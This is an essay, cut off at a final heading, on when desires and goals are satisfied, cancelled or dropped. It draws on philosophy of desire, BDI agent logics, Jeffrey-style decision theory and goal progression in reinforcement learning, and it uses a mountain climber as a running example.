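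In 2008 Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argued that desires such as the desire for a swim cause trouble for the standard view of desire. On that view, a desire relates a person to one proposition, and it is satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated otherwise. Suppose Tom wants to eat, loses the desire, and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. The standard view implies that his desire to eat has been satisfied, but McDaniel and Bradley think this is plainly wrong. If Tom instead goes to bed without eating after losing the desire, the standard view implies that his desire has been frustrated, and they think this is wrong too.

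They therefore proposed that a desire relates a person to two propositions, an object and a condition. If the condition holds, the desire is satisfied when the object comes about and frustrated when it doesn't. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled. The object of Tom's desire is that he eats, and the condition is, roughly, that he still wants to. An ordinary unconditional desire has a condition that holds whatever happens. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about their article, reports that they compare this to a conditional bet, which is called off without a winner or loser if its condition fails.

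The wording of Tom's condition is rough because the condition refers to the desire we are trying to define, and that desire includes the condition. McDaniel and Bradley had to complicate their analysis to avoid this circularity. Ashley Shaw considers the complication a reason to look for a simpler solution.

A desire can also easily seem cancelled when it isn't. McDaniel and Bradley suggested that the desire for a friend called Bob to be happy is conditional on his happiness not causing a billion deaths. The blog post objects that anyone who sacrificed Bob's happiness to prevent the deaths would still be sorry that he was unhappy, so the desire is outweighed rather than cancelled. Bradley agreed in a comment. Similarly, Yudkowsky's man who would let his sister die to save the Earth would still grieve for her. The post also treats wanting tea only if there is sugar as a desire for tea with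 sugar, which is frustrated when there is no sugar. The proposed test for whether a desire is cancelled is whether going without is in some way bad from the person's point of view.

Another test is to ask the person in advance. Someone who plans to have an ice cream later would say that she doesn't want her future self to have one if she no longer feels like it. The answers are less clear for the ambitions that people organise their lives around. Parfit thought that a child's desire to become a poet was not conditional on the child continuing to have it. *Theorizing about Desire* (2008), a post on the same blog, discusses a child who wants to be a fireman. The philosopher Liz Harman suggested that this child has an unconditional desire that he hasn't thought through, because he assumed he would still want the job as a man. The post replies that treating the desire as conditional explains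 why he is no worse off if he grows up to do something else.

That reply gives a theorist of well-being a reason to call the desire conditional, but it isn't evidence about what the child had in mind. If we asked him whether he wanted to be a fireman even if he would hate it, he might say no. But he might be considering the possibility for the first time, and so be adding a condition that his desire didn't have before we asked. The same may be true of the architect, if at twenty-five she had never thought about what she would want at seventy.

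### What Shaw's three kinds of satisfaction explain

Shaw thinks that McDaniel and Bradley's puzzle arises because "satisfied" has several meanings. It can mean that the world is as the person wanted. It can mean that the person's state of mind has a true content, as a true belief does. Or it can mean that the state of mind has ended in the normal way. Hunger normally ends when someone eats and feels full. If a hungry person takes a pill that erases her appetite, her desire to eat ends, but she hasn't satisfied it. Wittgenstein made a similar point when he said that if a man wants an apple and a punch in the stomach takes away his appetite, it doesn't follow that he wanted the punch.

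The second and third meanings also don't always apply together. Someone with an insatiable appetite may be eating, so the content of her desire to eat is true, but the desire shows no sign of ending.

Tom's polite meal is then less puzzling. He ate, so what he had wanted came true. But his desire had already ended, so the meal couldn't end it. Shaw argues that Tom's desire seems both satisfied and not satisfied only because we switch between two meanings of "satisfied".

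Shaw's treatment of the night when Tom goes to bed is less convincing. If "frustrated" means "not satisfied", Shaw accepts that Tom's desire was frustrated, because it didn't end through eating. If the word means something narrower, such as causing feelings of frustration, defenders of the standard view can replace it with "unsatisfied". Either way, Tom asleep and a man lying awake with hunger both have, or had, an unsatisfied desire to eat. McDaniel and Bradley introduced cancellation to capture the difference between such cases.

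Shaw explains part of this difference by the reasons that desires give. A desire to swim by moonlight gives you a reason to swim only while you have it, but a dead woman's wish for a certain song at her funeral still gives her executor a reason to play it. Shaw doesn't claim to have ruled out cancelled desires, and accepts that McDaniel and Bradley's theory may solve other puzzles better.

Shaw's idea of a normal ending is also easiest to apply to appetites, because our bodies have mechanisms for ending them. We have no comparable mechanism for ending an ambition to climb a mountain. The nearest equivalent is that the climber stops wanting to reach the summit because she knows she has reached it. If we count this as a normal ending, someone who accepts the death of desire principle can still distinguish the architect from her classmate. Both desires have ended, but only the architect's ended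 because she succeeded.

Oddie distinguishes them slightly differently, by what remains after a desire rather than by what ended it. The disappointed climber satisfied her desire if we go by how it ended, but not by Oddie's test. Only what remains matters for whether her utility function changed, and we would also need to know why she was disappointed. If she found the summit covered in litter, she may have learned something about the outcome without changing how she ranks histories. If the summit was exactly as she had pictured and she just stopped caring, her ranking has changed.

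### Putting a number on a lost goal

A utility function can give cancelled goals their own score. Suppose the climber's desire is conditional on her continuing to want the summit, and ignore everything else she cares about. With illustrative numbers, a history scores 1 if she reaches the summit while she still wants to, 0 if she goes on wanting it but never gets there, and *c* if she permanently stops wanting it before she gets there.

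We can measure *c* by offering her gambles, as with the three holidays. If *c* is 0.5, she is indifferent between being certain to lose the desire and taking a gamble with equal chances of reaching the summit and failing.

A hypnotist offers to permanently remove her desire to reach the summit. If she keeps the desire, her chance of reaching the summit is 0.2, so keeping it has an expected utility of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. Losing it has a utility of *c*. She prefers to lose the desire whenever *c* is greater than her chance of success, so she would lose it if *c* is 0.5 and keep it if *c* is 0.

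Her utility function is fixed in both cases. With *c* at 0.5, it scored histories in which she loses the desire at 0.5 before she met the hypnotist, and it scores them the same afterwards. The session changes only which histories are still possible. All of those now score 0.5, even one in which a friend flies her to the top by helicopter, so she is indifferent between going and staying at home. She is acting on the same function as before, though she looks like someone whose values have changed. Muehlhauser's reason for preserving a goal doesn't apply to her, because she does better without the goal by her present standard.

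This makes sense only if the wanting mentioned in the condition is something other than the ranking itself. Bradley's remarks in the comments on *Desires with Presuppositions* suggest how the two could differ. He thinks of a desire as something "warmer" than a preference, such as an urge, and thinks preferences can result from urges, likes, value judgments and other attitudes. If wanting is an urge, a person can have preferences about her own urges. A hungry man with no food may prefer to lose his appetite, and his utility function need not change when he loses it.

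If her goal is unconditional, any history in which she reaches the summit scores 1 and any other scores 0, whatever she wants at the time. Losing the desire does not itself affect the score. But if she loses interest she will probably never go, so before the session she would rank losing interest about as low as failing. If the hypnotist also made her think a life without the climb was just as good as one with it, he would have changed her utility function.

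The obvious option in the blog post is for a utilitarian to give satisfied desires positive value, frustrated ones negative value and cancelled ones none. If success is worth 1 and failure −1, a cancelled desire is halfway between them, and *c* is 0.5 on a scale from 0 for failure to 1 for success. If failure is worth only −0.1, *c* is about 0.09, and the climber should keep her desire if her chance of success is 0.2. So people who agree that a cancelled desire has no value may still disagree about whether to abandon a desire, because they disagree about how bad failure is.

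A later comment on the post suggests that someone with a conditional desire would rather satisfy it than have it cancelled, which would put *c* below 1. It could also be below 0. A woman whose partner is missing may refuse a treatment that would stop her wanting him back, even if she knows he is very unlikely to return. If she thinks it would be worse to stop caring than to keep hoping in vain, she would refuse it even if she had no chance of seeing him again.

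## When does an agent designed to commit to goals let one go?

Someone who programs a robot to climb has to decide whether it keeps trying to reach a summit that no longer exists, even if philosophers leave open whether a climber would still desire to reach it. Researchers who design agents with beliefs, desires and intentions have therefore written explicit rules for when an agent may drop a goal.

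### Why commit to a goal at all?

People can't work out their best course of action afresh at every moment, as an agent with unlimited time to think could. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, calls human beings planning creatures. They settle in advance on what they will do, sometimes by picking one of several equally attractive options, and their plans then guide and coordinate their later actions. For example, a climber who has booked a guide for July arranges her work around the trip and doesn't reconsider every morning whether to go. Bratman concludes that an intention is a distinct state of mind, which we can't reduce to desires and beliefs.

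Desires alone are poorly suited to guiding what an agent does. In their course slides *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, Herzig and Lorini (2009) point out that someone may want to marry Ann and also want to marry Beth, or may want something she believes is impossible. She also can't make a new plan whenever the world changes, so she needs to choose some desires that she can satisfy together and stick with them.

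An agent shouldn't stick with its commitments for ever. *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (Munindar Singh, 1991) gives the example of someone committed to being at the airport at six. If no taxi stops, he walks to a better spot, rents a car or asks a friend for a lift. His commitment also saves him from spending all day planning for an evening in a café. But if he is so committed that he hijacks a bus, he may regret it for the rest of his life.

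According to Herzig and Lorini's summary of Bratman, people abandon an intention only when they believe that they have satisfied it, that it is impossible, or that they no longer need it because they have achieved the higher intention it served.

### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, developed a logic in which an agent's commitment to a goal consists in the conditions under which it can drop the goal. They meant the logic as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. Its central notion is the persistent goal. In the notation of Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, lightly adapted, the definition is:

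P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ CHOOSE(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER p))

Here x is the agent and p is what she wants to bring about. The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", and □ means "from now on, always". LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some time. BEFORE(A, B) means that if B ever comes true, A has come true by then.

Under the definition, the agent has chosen that p come about later, believes that p isn't true yet, and won't give up the choice until she believes either that p is true or that it never will be.

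Let p be "the climber is standing on the summit". She has chosen to get there and knows that she hasn't yet, so she meets the first two clauses. If she breaks her ankle but thinks she could go next year, the third clause requires her to keep the goal. She may drop the goal if she believes that she is on the summit or that an eruption has destroyed it.

In fact, she then has to let it go. In this logic, an agent chooses something if it is true in all the courses of events she has selected, and she can select only from those she believes possible. Once she believes that the summit has gone, she doesn't reach it in any course of events she can select. Once she believes that she is standing on it, LATER p is false in all of them, because p is already true. The third clause keeps her from letting go before she has one of these beliefs.

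A false belief is enough to end the goal, as it is under Lauria's death of desire principle, but here a belief that success is impossible also ends it. If the climber believed a false report of an eruption, she would lose her persistent goal. If she later learned that the summit was intact, the definition would not restore the goal, and she would have to choose it again.

Now suppose that she loses interest in August, when the summit is still there and she hasn't climbed it. The third clause is about what actually happens later, so she didn't have a persistent goal in June, however determined she felt. Nobody can drop a persistent goal out of boredom, but only because a goal dropped that way doesn't count as persistent. The definition therefore isn't evidence about whether real agents keep their goals.

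The definition also treats belief as all or nothing. If a forecast lowers the climber's chance of success from 95 per cent to 1 per cent, she must keep the goal, because she doesn't believe that she will never succeed. But the definition doesn't require her to act, so she may keep the goal for years without setting out.

Herzig and Lorini found a technical problem with using an agent's beliefs to decide when a goal is over. Suppose a donor wants to help a stranger without ever believing that she has. She can't believe she has achieved this, because she would have to believe both that she had helped him and that she didn't believe it. Herzig and Lorini solve the problem by redefining achievement goals so that having the goal that p means having the goal of believing that p. This lets the agent tell when to stop, but it is a poor account of a terminal goal. A climber who wants to stand on the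 summit would not get what she wants by being hypnotized into believing she had.

### Goals held for a reason

The climber may be running up stairs every evening only to get fit for the mountain. If she gives up the climb, she should also stop running, but the definition above doesn't allow this if she hasn't reached the fitness she was aiming for and still could.

Cohen and Levesque therefore also allowed an agent to have a goal relative to other goals, intentions or beliefs. In Herzig and Lorini's version of this relativised goal, the third clause includes a further condition, q:

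BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ q, ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER p))

For the stairs, q could be "she no longer intends to climb the mountain". It could also be about someone else. If she is carrying the tent only because she thinks her partner will bring the stove, she can leave the tent behind once she learns he isn't coming. Cohen and Levesque used goals of this kind for a preliminary account of commitments between people.

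Herzig and Lorini leave q unspecified, so a relativised goal may involve hardly any commitment. If q is "she no longer feels like it", the goal is the unambitious whim that Gloor's reader described. For a terminal goal, q can't be the loss of some higher goal, because the agent doesn't want the thing for the sake of anything else. The agent can then drop the goal only if it believes the goal is achieved or impossible, unless the goal has another kind of condition, such as the architect's unstated assumption that she would retire.

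### Three kinds of commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treated intention as a basic attitude rather than defining it in terms of choice. This let them describe different agents by varying the rules for keeping intentions. They also represented the future as a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent.

An agent with *blind* commitment keeps an intention until she believes she has achieved it. An agent with *single-minded* commitment also drops it if she no longer believes it is possible. An agent with *open-minded* commitment keeps it until either she believes she has achieved it or it stops being one of her goals.

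Suppose the eruption destroys the summit and the climber hears about it. A single-minded climber gives up her intention. An open-minded one does too, because Rao and Georgeff allow an agent to have a goal only if it believes it can achieve it. If the climber had instead lost interest while the summit was still there, only the open-minded one would give up.

A blindly committed climber still intends to reach the summit after it has gone. The other axioms in Rao and Georgeff's full system imply that an agent believes she can achieve whatever she intends, and that she eventually gives up every intention. They prove that a blindly committed agent who obeys these axioms will eventually believe she has succeeded. So the climber can obey the axioms and stay blindly committed only by refusing to accept that the summit has gone, and eventually believing that she has stood on it. Blind commitment is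 therefore a poor rule for any agent whose goals may become impossible.

Rao and Georgeff say that single-minded commitment, in an agent whose beliefs are true, matches the "fanatical" commitment of Cohen and Levesque's unrelativised goals. But the two rules differ when the agent is unsure. Suppose the climber hears an unconfirmed rumour of the eruption. She no longer believes that she can reach the summit, but she doesn't believe that she can't. A single-minded climber gives up, while Cohen and Levesque's climber has to wait for confirmation.

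### Singh's objections

Singh thought that Cohen and Levesque had made intentions too hard to give up. In his 1991 example, Joe intends to go to Mars, but changes his mind when he realises he doesn't want to suffer through the training. He hasn't been to Mars, and he could still go, so under the original definition he can't drop the intention. Singh argues that the relativised version doesn't help either, because Joe's reason for going was to be in the history books as a pioneer of interplanetary travel, and he may still want that.

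A defender of the relativised version could reply that q can be any condition, including "the training turns out to be unbearable". That would release Joe, but he would have needed to include this condition, and every other discovery that might reasonably put him off, when he formed the intention.

We might instead let Joe give up when going to Mars is no longer worth the trouble. Singh thinks this would make intentions pointless. Joe would keep an intention for as long as it was useful, which is trivially true of any rational agent. And if he checked at every moment whether Mars was still worth the trouble, he would be doing all the thinking he was supposed to avoid by having an intention.

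Singh's own proposal treats commitment as a budget. When an agent deliberates and adopts an intention, she sets her commitment to it equal to the utility she expects from achieving it. Each action she takes toward the intention then uses up some of that commitment. She has to reconsider only when too little remains for any further action, though she may reconsider earlier.

For example, suppose the climber expects a utility of 10 from the summit and each attempt uses up 4. After two failed attempts she has 2 left, which isn't enough for a third, so she reconsiders and may either drop the intention or adopt it again. If she still expects a utility of 10, she starts again with a commitment of 10, and the 8 she has already used doesn't count against going. Under this rule, she can give up a goal that she has neither achieved nor found impossible, without having to reconsider it every morning.

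Singh also derives that an agent is never more committed to a means than to the end it serves. Rao and Georgeff, by contrast, call an agent particularly interesting if she is open-minded about her ends but single-minded about her means. If the climber were like this, she might lose interest in the mountain and still run up the stairs every evening. Singh's result seems more sensible when the means has no other use.

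In 1992 Singh raised three further problems, which Creel and colleagues tried to repair. One concerns a theorem of Cohen and Levesque's, which assumes that nobody keeps an unachieved goal for ever. Suppose the climber has a persistent goal of reaching the summit, never comes to believe that she can't, and is never wrong about whether she is there. She must eventually give up the goal, and she can do so only by believing that she is on the summit, so she must really be there. But the proof doesn't depend on her climbing, so it implies that she will reach the summit even if she does nothing to get there.

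Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents don't put things off for ever. If the climber never comes to believe that the summit is out of reach, she must at some point have a plan that she believes will get her there, and believe that she is about to carry it out. The theorem then depends on her doing something, which removes the absurd result, but only by ruling out procrastinators. Someone who always intends to go next summer, and still intends to when she dies, breaks both the new assumption and the old one.

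Another problem Singh raises is that the theory doesn't let an agent intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A lumberjack can have a persistent goal of having swung an axe only if he believes he hasn't just swung it. Creel and colleagues respond by attaching an expected outcome to each action. The lumberjack intends a deeper cut with each stroke, so each intention is different. Similarly, a climber who goes up the same mountain every year could have a new goal each time. It's still unclear whether she has a series of terminal goals or one lasting fondness for the mountain.

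The remaining problem is that Cohen and Levesque's definition requires an agent with several intentions to know in advance how she will fit together the steps of all her plans. Creel and colleagues introduce a weaker kind of intention, which commits her to bringing something about even if she doesn't yet know how. The climber can then intend both to climb the mountain and to finish her tax return without having decided what to do on which day.

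These repairs all leave the rule for dropping a persistent goal as it was, so Joe still has to go through the training.

### Blocked goals that can come back

A goal may be out of reach only because the agent is busy with something more important. Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, let an agent keep such a goal without acting on it. The agent has a prioritized list of goals, which may conflict. Starting from the top, it chooses each goal that is compatible with what it knows and with the goals it has already chosen. The rest become inactive but stay on the list. The agent repeats this selection whenever something happens.

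In their example, a woman wants to be rich always, to get a PhD eventually, and to be happy always, in that order of priority. She knows that getting a PhD is incompatible with being rich and with being happy, so she chooses to be rich and happy, and the PhD becomes inactive. Then she goes bankrupt. Being rich always is now impossible, so she chooses the next goal on the list, the PhD. Being happy becomes inactive because it conflicts with the PhD.

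To see what she would lose by deleting the PhD from her list, suppose that being rich is worth 4 to her, the PhD 2 and being happy 1. These numbers are illustrative, but they give the same order of priority, because each goal is worth more than all the lower ones together. Before the bankruptcy, she can get 4 + 1 = 5 by being rich and happy, or 2 by getting the PhD. Afterwards, she can get 2 from the PhD or 1 from being happy. If she had permanently dropped the PhD when it first conflicted with being rich, she would now get only 1, from being happy, instead of 2.

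This counts as a loss only if she still values the PhD. If she came to value it at 0 when she dropped it, being happy would be the best she could do by her new values, and she wouldn't regret anything. The example therefore shows that deleting a goal from the list of things to consider can leave an agent worse off when its values stay the same.

Khan and Lespérance have a separate operation for dropping a goal, so their agent can also remove the PhD from the list altogether. Their logic defines the effects of dropping a goal, but not when an agent should drop one. An achieved goal doesn't need to be dropped. Once the woman has her PhD, every possible future includes her having earned it, so the goal no longer affects what she chooses.

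Goals that serve other goals work differently. In an earlier paper, *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, Khan and Lespérance argued that an agent should drop a subgoal when its parent goal becomes impossible, or when she achieves or drops the parent. They make a subgoal depend on its parent by storing the two together. For instance, the woman may work hard to be rich, and stay energetic to work hard. If she drops the goal of working hard, she also loses the goal of staying energetic, but she still wants to be rich.

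The agents in these papers have knowledge, which is always true, and no beliefs that could turn out false. A goal they know to be impossible therefore never becomes active again, though goals blocked for other reasons can. Khan and Lespérance leave beliefs for later work. If they extended the framework in the obvious way, a climber who had believed a false report of an eruption would resume her goal when she learned the truth, without having to choose it again.

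The woman's chosen goals aren't persistent in Cohen and Levesque's sense, because after the bankruptcy she stops pursuing happiness without having dropped it, achieved it for good or found it impossible. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that this departs from Bratman, whose agents save effort by not constantly reconsidering everything. They describe their agent as idealised and admit that it may waste resources by working out its best set of goals at every step. Singh's argument about Joe also applies here, since an agent that always looks for the best available option has little need for commitment. Remembering an inactive goal takes few resources, so a designer could combine such a list with Singh's budget and have the agent go through the list only when a budget runs out.

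### Are these goals ends or plans?

If a persistent goal is a plan, we can't infer anything about the utility function when an agent drops it, and much of this research supports reading the goals as plans. Bratman, describing how people organise their actions over time, treated intentions as parts of plans. A handbook chapter, *BDI Logics* (2015), describes intentions as desires to which the agent is committed, so an agent can lose the commitment and still have the desire. Rao and Georgeff also treat goals as desires that the agent has chosen, and require them to be consistent and achievable, though desires in general need not be. Khan and Lespérance separate desires from commitments most clearly, because their agent has a list of what it wants and a set of chosen goals that it is trying to achieve. In the dispute between Wang and Muehlhauser, Wang's actively pursued goals resemble the chosen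 goals, while Muehlhauser's final goals resemble the list.

One can also argue that some persistent goals are terminal. Rao and Georgeff explicitly apply their rules to ends as well as means, but by an end they mean any condition the agent wants to be true, as opposed to an action. Being fit is therefore an end even if the climber wants it only in order to climb the mountain. A better argument rests on Cohen and Levesque's theory, which defines an agent's goals and intentions using only belief, choice, action and time. Herzig and Lorini note that desires are not its focus. An unrelativised goal doesn't depend on any other goal. If someone built a robot with a single goal of this kind and no other motives, it would be natural to call that goal terminal, and nothing in the design would represent a desire that remained after the robot dropped it.

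Even so, the loss of the goal wouldn't show that the robot now ranked histories differently. Cohen and Levesque's agent can choose only among courses of events that it believes possible. Once the robot believes that the summit has gone, we can't tell from its choices whether it would prefer a history in which it got there. Its owner could test this by telling it that the report was false and seeing whether it set off again. If it did, the simplest explanation would be that its ranking had never changed.

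Joe's case also suggests that persistent goals are plans. Suppose he wants to go to Mars for its own sake, but has always thought the trip wouldn't be worth years of misery. When he learns that the training would be that bad, he gives up, so his goal wasn't persistent. But he would still go if he could skip the training, and he ranks complete histories as he did before. An agent can therefore break Cohen and Levesque's rule when its beliefs about what the goal requires change, even though its utility function stays the same.

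## Can a utility function stay fixed while the agent's goals come and go?

Joe gave up on going to Mars because he learned how miserable the training would be, but he didn't change how he ranked complete histories. An agent can also stop pursuing a goal because it has achieved it, without changing its ranking. Decision theorists can show this with numbers, either by comparing the goal with what the agent already expects or by assigning utilities to complete histories.

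### Wanting what you already have

In *The Logic of Decision*, Richard Jeffrey assigned desirabilities to propositions, such as "the climber reaches the summit". A proposition can be true in many possible worlds, each a complete history. Its desirability is the average value of those worlds, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each is, given that the proposition is true.

Let A be the proposition that the climber reaches the summit. Suppose that every world in which A is true is worth 10 to her, every other world is worth 0, and she gives herself a 0.3 chance of success. Her status quo, meaning what she can expect as things stand, is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, so A is 7 better than the status quo. Once she reaches the summit and knows it, the status quo is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10, and A is no better than that. The difference has fallen from 7 to 0, although worlds in which she reaches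 the summit are still worth 10 and all others are still worth 0.

The difference equals the chance of failure multiplied by the gap in value between the two kinds of world. For the climber before she set out, this was 0.7 × 10 = 7. The difference falls to 0 if she succeeds, because she can no longer fail, or if she loses interest, because she then values both kinds of world equally.

On Jeffrey's scale, zero is the status quo, so A falls from 7 to 0 when the climber succeeds. In his words, "one who believes that a proposition is true cannot desire that it be true". This is a numerical form of the death of desire principle. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) links it to an interpretation that Leonard Savage suggested to Jeffrey, on which desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. If you are almost certain to survive the day, hearing that you will survive is hardly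 news, but hearing that you won't would be devastating. Similarly, a climber with a 0.9 chance of success would be only 1 better off if she succeeded but 9 worse off if she failed, so the gap between success and failure is still 10.

David Lewis assumed instead that the desirability of a proposition doesn't depend on how likely it is to be true. Orri Stefánsson, in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, attributes this assumption to Jeffrey as well, which is surprising given what Jeffrey wrote about believing and desiring. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, explains how both ideas can seem to follow from Jeffrey's theory. When A becomes certain, we can keep the value of every world fixed, so that A keeps its value and the status quo rises to the same value. Or we can keep the status quo at 0 by lowering the value of every world. On that scale, worlds with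 the climb are worth 7 before she sets out and 0 afterwards, and worlds without it go from −3 to −10.

Schwarz compares arguing over which method is right to arguing over whether temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Subtracting 7 from the value of every world doesn't change any choice between gambles, so on either scale the climber has the same utility function before and after the ascent.

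### Events we suppose will happen

Decision theorists also disagree about how desirable an event is once we suppose that it will occur. In *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, Richard Bradley (2022) measures the desirability of B given A as V(B|A) = V(AB) − V(A), where V(AB) is the desirability of both coming true. If B is the same as A, this gives V(A) − V(A) = 0. So if we suppose that the climber will reach the summit, her reaching it is neither desirable nor undesirable.

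Schwarz illustrates the reasoning behind the formula with two unrelated things that are worth $5 each to you, so that having both is worth $10. If you suppose you already have one of them, you should be willing to pay $5 for the other, not $10. By the same reasoning, you should pay nothing for something you suppose you already have.

James Joyce objected that an event can still be desirable when we know or assume it will happen. He measures the desirability of B given A by how good it would be if both were true, without subtracting anything. He thinks we need such a measure to make choices. In his example, someone is deciding whether to go birding or surfing and doesn't know whether her friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit.

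Suppose birding is worth 8 if the friend brings binoculars and 2 if he brings a wetsuit, while surfing is worth 10 with the wetsuit and 0 with the binoculars. He brings binoculars with probability 0.6 and the wetsuit otherwise. Birding then has an expected value of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6, and surfing has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. But if she supposes that she will go birding and moves the zero to what she then expects, her situation is worth 0. It is also worth 0 if she supposes that she will go surfing, so she can't use these values to choose between the two.

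Bradley replies that the agent can compare, from her current standpoint, the situation that birding would bring about with the one that surfing would bring about. This gives the same 5.6 and 4, and she doesn't need to compare one supposition with another. He accepts that Joyce's measure is also legitimate, but they still disagree about whether comparisons between different suppositions can serve as a foundation for decision theory. Bradley thinks we can make them only if we already have at least rough numerical desirabilities.

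This dispute matters less for the climber than it might seem, because she ranks a life with the climb above a life without it on either measure. After her ascent, she would give up nothing to make it true that she had climbed the mountain, but she may be very glad that she did. Bradley's measure captures what she would give up, and Joyce's captures her gladness. The difference is similar to Oddie's distinction between prospective and thin desires.

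### When every continuation scores the same

A utility function over histories can stay fixed while goals come and go, without any shift of scale. In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) describe planning agents that choose between plans by considering the histories, or "chronicles", each might produce. In the simplest case, a chronicle has utility 1 if the goal holds when the plan ends and 0 if it doesn't. They showed that maximising the chance of achieving a goal always agrees with maximising expected utility only if the utility function has just two values, one for chronicles that achieve the goal and one for those that don't.

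The climber wants to have stood on the summit at some point, not to be there at the end, so we can give a history utility 1 if she is on the summit at any moment in it and 0 otherwise. Before the ascent, some of the histories still open to her have utility 1 and others have utility 0, so she has a reason to train. Once she has reached the summit, every history still open to her has utility 1, whatever she does next. As long as she is certain that she got there, the goal no longer gives her a reason to do one thing rather than another.

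Now suppose that learning a particular cello suite adds 1 to the utility of a history and reaching the summit adds 10. A season of training would raise her chance of reaching the summit by 0.2, which is worth 2. A season of practice would raise her chance of learning the suite by 0.5, which is worth 0.5, so she trains. Once she has reached the summit, more training adds nothing and practice still adds 0.5, so she takes up the cello. Her utility function is the same as before, though her friends may think she has stopped loving mountains and started loving music.

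Finishing one goal can also change how much another is worth. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of having a truck fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m., where doing one without the other is of little use. If doing both is worth 1 and doing only one is worth 0.1, then loading the truck adds 0.1 if it has no fuel but 0.9 if it is already fuelled. Richard Ngo mentions the opposite effect in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), where a person who has just won a million dollars will probably care less about other cash prizes. In both cases, a single function over combinations of outcomes can account for the change.

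### Rewriting a goal after each event

An agent that cares about histories can keep track of how much of its goal it has achieved without a complete memory of its past, if the goal is rewritten after each event to describe only what remains. Bacchus and Kabanza developed this procedure, called formula progression, in the 1990s. In *LTL2Action* (2021), Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues used it to train agents that learn from numerical rewards, with goals written in linear temporal logic.

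Suppose the forecast gives the climber three days of possible weather. Her goal is to reach the summit today, tomorrow or the day after:

S ∨ ○(S ∨ ○S)

Here S means "she is on the summit", ∨ means "or", and ○ means "at the next step", which here is the next day. At the end of each day, we replace any S that is not inside a ○ with "true" if she reached the summit that day and with "false" if she didn't. Then we remove the outermost ○, because the next day is about to begin.

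1. On the first day she waits out a storm. The goal becomes "false ∨ (S ∨ ○S)", which simplifies to S ∨ ○S. She has two days left.
2. On the second day she gets only as far as the high camp. The goal becomes S, so she has to reach the summit on the third day.
3. On the third day the goal becomes "true" if she reaches the summit and "false" if she turns back.

"True" means that she has finished the goal, and "false" means that she can no longer meet it.

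A goal with no deadline, such as "At some moment, S", becomes "true" when she reaches the summit and otherwise stays as it is. It never becomes "false", even if an eruption destroys the summit, because the rewriting rules follow from what the formula means and contain no information about volcanoes. She has to infer from her beliefs about the world that she has no chance. Rewriting can therefore identify an impossible goal only when events contradict the goal itself, for instance when she misses a deadline or breaks a prohibition. The prohibition "never touch a blue square" becomes "false" if the agent touches one, but no finite series of events can make it "true".

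Vaezipoor and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 when the formula becomes "true", −1 when it becomes "false", and 0 otherwise. In one of their tasks, an agent has to visit a red square and then a green one. Reaching green should earn the reward only if the agent has already been to red, so the reward depends on the history. Once the agent has been to red, the remaining goal is just "go to green". The researchers proved that an agent can do as well using its present situation and the remaining goal as it could using its whole history. The agent pursues the same task throughout, even though the remaining goal changes from "red then green" to "green" to "true".

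The remaining goal has to include the steps that the agent isn't working on yet, because those steps can guide its current choices. In another of their examples, two rooms each have a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other a green one. The doors lock behind the agent. If its task is to visit blue and then green, an agent that considers only "go to blue" may walk into the wrong room and get stuck. When the final colour is equally likely to be red or green, such an agent succeeds half the time. An agent that considers the whole remaining goal picks the right room.

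Researchers still use the method, but *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) points out that an agent rewarded only when its formula becomes "true" can learn only goals that some finite series of events could complete. A goal such as returning to the green square repeatedly forever never becomes "true" or "false", and an open-ended maintenance goal never becomes "true". For these goals, a fixed utility function gives no point at which the agent has succeeded and can stop.

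### Deadlines and partial success

Most deadlines are less strict than the climber's three days. Someone who wants a delivery by noon would usually rather have it at 12:05 than the next morning. Haddawy and Hanks handle this by giving each hour a weight and multiplying it by how well the agent does in that hour.

In their example, a driver delivers up to 10 tons of tomatoes an hour to a warehouse. Deliveries are equally valuable from 8 a.m. to noon, then lose value steadily until midnight and are worth nothing after that. The five hourly points from 8 a.m. to noon each have a weight of 1/10. The weight is 12/156 at 1 p.m. and falls by 1/156 every hour, reaching 1/156 at midnight. The weights through noon add up to 1/2, as do the later ones.

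A driver who delivers full loads all morning has therefore secured a score of 0.5 just after noon and can still earn another 0.5. If she keeps delivering full loads every hour through 8 p.m., the four remaining deliveries can add only 10/156, or about 0.06. After midnight she can add nothing. Her reason to deliver tomatoes weakens over the day, although how she values deliveries at each hour does not change.

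Goals can also be partly complete. Suppose the climber assigns a utility of 0.6 to a history in which she gets only to the shoulder below the summit, and 1 to a history in which she reaches the top. If she turns back at the shoulder, she can still add 0.4 by reaching the top on another attempt. She may decide that 0.4 isn't worth the danger, though she would have accepted the same danger for the full 1. There is then no simple answer to whether she has achieved her goal or given it up, because she has achieved part of it and no longer thinks the rest is worth pursuing.

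Haddawy and Hanks also account for the agent's use of time, fuel and other resources. This matters once a goal is finished. If the climber cared only about having reached the summit, she would be indifferent between resting and climbing the mountain again. If she also dislikes effort even slightly, she will rest.

### Telling finished, dormant and dropped goals apart

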